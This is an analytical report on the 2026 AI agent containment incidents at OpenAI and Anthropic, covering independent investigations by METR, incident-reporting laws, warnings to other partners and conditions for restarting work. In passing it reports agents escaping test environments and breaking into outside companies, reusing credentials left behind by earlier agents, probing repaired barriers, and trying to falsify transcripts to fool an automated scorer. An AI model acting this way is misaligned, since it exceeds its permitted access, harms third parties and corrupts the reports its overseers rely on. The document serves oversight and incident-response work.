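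On 28 July, the day before it started work at OpenAI, METR set out what an outside investigation should cover. The Decoder describes two parts. In the first, investigators would establish what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. In the second, they would look for root causes, checking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes. METR would like investigators to be able to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

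At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had six days and an agreed list of seven questions, nearly all about the first part. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators' summary, published by Redwood Research, lists the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies as out of scope. They also could not look into whether the research model might have passed its habits on to released models, for example by generating their training data, which is probably the most important omission for anyone worried about the next model generation.

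The investigators had no access to the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had encrypted it and restricted access after the incident. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but doing it this way also prevents the kind of reruns that changed Anthropic's explanation of its incidents. A developer should keep an isolated copy that approved investigators can run.

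Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow, and objected that OpenAI could redact the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators back. The complaint about scope is fair, but OpenAI deserves some credit on the data. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice after the investigators raised questions about the first datasets. It also let them interview nine researchers in some depth and supplied about $400,000 worth of computing credits. METR took no payment.

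METR writes that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This disclosure helps readers, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back isn't fully independent.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Terms at Anthropic have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues, whose October review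 Anthropic could have vetoed, expect different terms for future work.

In an early example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know where they are relying on METR's word, which is much better than a silent omission. But other companies can't use the redacted evidence to check their own systems.

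In August Anthropic also said it was planning an independent review of its containment failures by METR. METR's list of updates did not include the review in late November, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't been published, because the list omits METR's August report on Hugging Face. Until the review is available, the main analysis of why Anthropic's models misbehaved is Anthropic's own.

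All of these arrangements depend on a developer's consent. Critics cite the NTSB as a model because it can investigate without a manufacturer's consent. It can issue subpoenas, and it writes the findings itself, although manufacturers supply engineers and submit their own analyses, as Boeing did over the rudder. The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the US transportation department has to respond within 90 days to those it receives.

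No American agency has a similar role for AI. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that none has both the mandate and the expertise, and call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony while working with groups such as METR. In the meantime, politicians can demand answers. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the intrusion, with answers due by 1 October. Such inquiries can reveal who knew what and when, which METR wasn't allowed to examine, but a Senate subcommittee is poorly equipped to rerun a model.

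The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked an outside company. That seems right for the events of May and June, since OpenAI described them publicly only after the intrusion. But Anthropic found and disclosed its January incident before anyone outside had noticed it. Still, learning mainly from failures with an outside victim means missing the early cases in a series, when stopping is least disruptive.

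### Warning the other customers

If Anthropic had noticed its January incident in Irregular's environment at the time and told Irregular, the warning would have come about four months before Google's models broke into three companies through another Irregular test. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a case of its own only two days later, so almost all of the delay was in detection.

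The practices Anthropic published in August cover isolation, scope and monitoring, but not a partner's duty to warn its other customers. A developer could make these warnings dependable by adding them to its contract with the partner. The contract could require the partner to notify every customer using the same kind of environment within, say, two days of a suspected failure, without naming the company affected.

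A useful warning can fit on one page. The recipient needs to know which environment was involved, when the failure happened, which safeguard failed, roughly how the agent got out, and what to look for in its own logs. The warning should also list any accounts, messages or credentials that agents left behind, because another developer's agents may find them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's test. None of this requires disclosing how a model was trained, so Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence wouldn't apply.

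A warning should go out before anyone knows the root cause. In January, it would have been enough to tell Irregular's customers to check whether their offline tests could reach the internet. The later explanation helps them choose lasting fixes, but waiting for it would have delayed the warning by months.

Developers can do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state lawmakers, including Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, are asking the leading companies to go further and form an industry-wide pact. Any voluntary scheme depends on a company recognising that it has something to report, which OpenAI's staff did not fully do in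 June.

### What the law requires

Reporting laws could reduce that discretion, but the main ones focus on harm and were not written with repeated near misses in mind.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a first report | Must the developer report repeats? | Must it show that the fix worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | In force; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Partly, through related patterns and near misses | No |
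| California's SB 53 | In force since January | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | No |

The EU's reporting rules come closest to what someone investigating repeated failures would want. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Under the code, which gives developers a recognised way to comply, a report should include a root cause analysis, the response, and any patterns probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The developer should update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It should also revise its risk report on a model if incidents seriously undermine the case that the model's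 risk is acceptable.

Those duties have gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined to in 2025, although the act still applies to it. The act mainly covers models that a developer has put on the European market, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less clear how far the duties apply to the unreleased research model that led the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer can also describe a corrective measure in its final report without showing that it tested the measure.

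California's law is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt in any of the summer's failures. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their transcripts, but mostly to fool an automated scorer, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it.

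New York's act shortens the deadline but, after amendments, largely follows California's definitions. The version the legislature first passed also covered critical failures of technical controls that showed an increased risk of serious harm. That version would have suited containment failures better, because they often give warning before anyone is harmed.

California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that would assess AI developers' safety. *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the bill's progress in early September. It predates the final outcome, so a developer should check the bill's status before relying on it. An assessment could include retesting old repairs, but only if the standards required it.

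None of the three laws in the table requires a developer to show that a fix worked. American rules based on an international quality standard do require medical device makers to act on the causes of faults to prevent recurrence, then review whether the action was effective. AI reporting laws could also ask developers to state in the final report whether anything similar has happened before and what test shows that the fix works.

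### A checklist for restarting

Until a law sets conditions for restarting, developers have to set their own. The conditions below are based on what went wrong during the summer's repairs, and the last column applies them to OpenAI's restart on 7 July. They assume that the new model has passed its regression tests and that the developer has restored the relevant safety claims.

| Condition for restarting | Why it matters | OpenAI on 7 July |
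|---|---|---|
| The developer has removed or isolated the shared cause, wherever it occurs | Agents soon found another flaw in the rebuilt service | Not met: the service stayed in use |
| It has revoked stolen credentials and cleared what agents left behind | On 19 July agents used a key that earlier agents had left | Partly met: it revoked the agents' credentials |
| It has a complete list of affected models and running jobs | OpenAI found another checkpoint on 29 July, after its shutdown | Unknown |
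| A drill has ended a real run automatically | The shutdown failed on 20 September | Unknown |
| Whoever approves the restart has read every earlier alert about the same cause | The response leaders didn't know about the message board | Not met |
| Affected organisations and other users of the same partner or software have had a warning | Other customers may have the same fault | Partly met: OpenAI told the software's maker |
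| Written limits state what will stop the work again | Nobody should have to settle this during an alert | Unknown |

Work should resume in stages, starting with short, closely watched runs that have no outside connection. OpenAI now decides on each type of work separately and doesn't automatically approve even its lower-risk security tests. The developer should treat any attempt by an agent to probe the repaired barrier as a reason to pause, even if the attempt fails. Under this condition, three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July would have delayed the next day's restart.

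### The cost of stopping too readily

Every stop has drawbacks. Pausing a security test delays information about what a model can do, and that information also helps defenders. Staff who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones, as Anthropic's reviewers did with flawed training tasks. People may also stop reporting odd behavior if their reports regularly halt a colleague's project.

A simple calculation helps to match the stop to the evidence. Stopping is worthwhile when

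probability of a real failure × harm prevented > cost of stopping

Suppose that pausing one run for a day costs $50,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. The developer should pause the run if doing so has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing a break-in. Pausing a whole training programme for $20 million would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent the break-in, so the developer would need evidence of something worse or of several failures to come. A repeated failure provides such evidence, because it shows that the last repair didn't work and that the same cause may produce more failures.

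The figures are invented, but they illustrate why developers should be quick to stop single runs and slower to stop everything. Developers can also make stopping less disruptive. A training run that saves its state often loses little work when paused, and OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task, so that responders can stop a group of runs without halting the whole company's work.

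The calculation also shows a conflict of interest, because the developer bears the losses from a pause while much of the harm from a break-in falls on others. A company that counts only its own losses will wait too long to pause, even if it estimates the probabilities correctly. This is a good reason to let someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule decide when to restart after a repeat failure.
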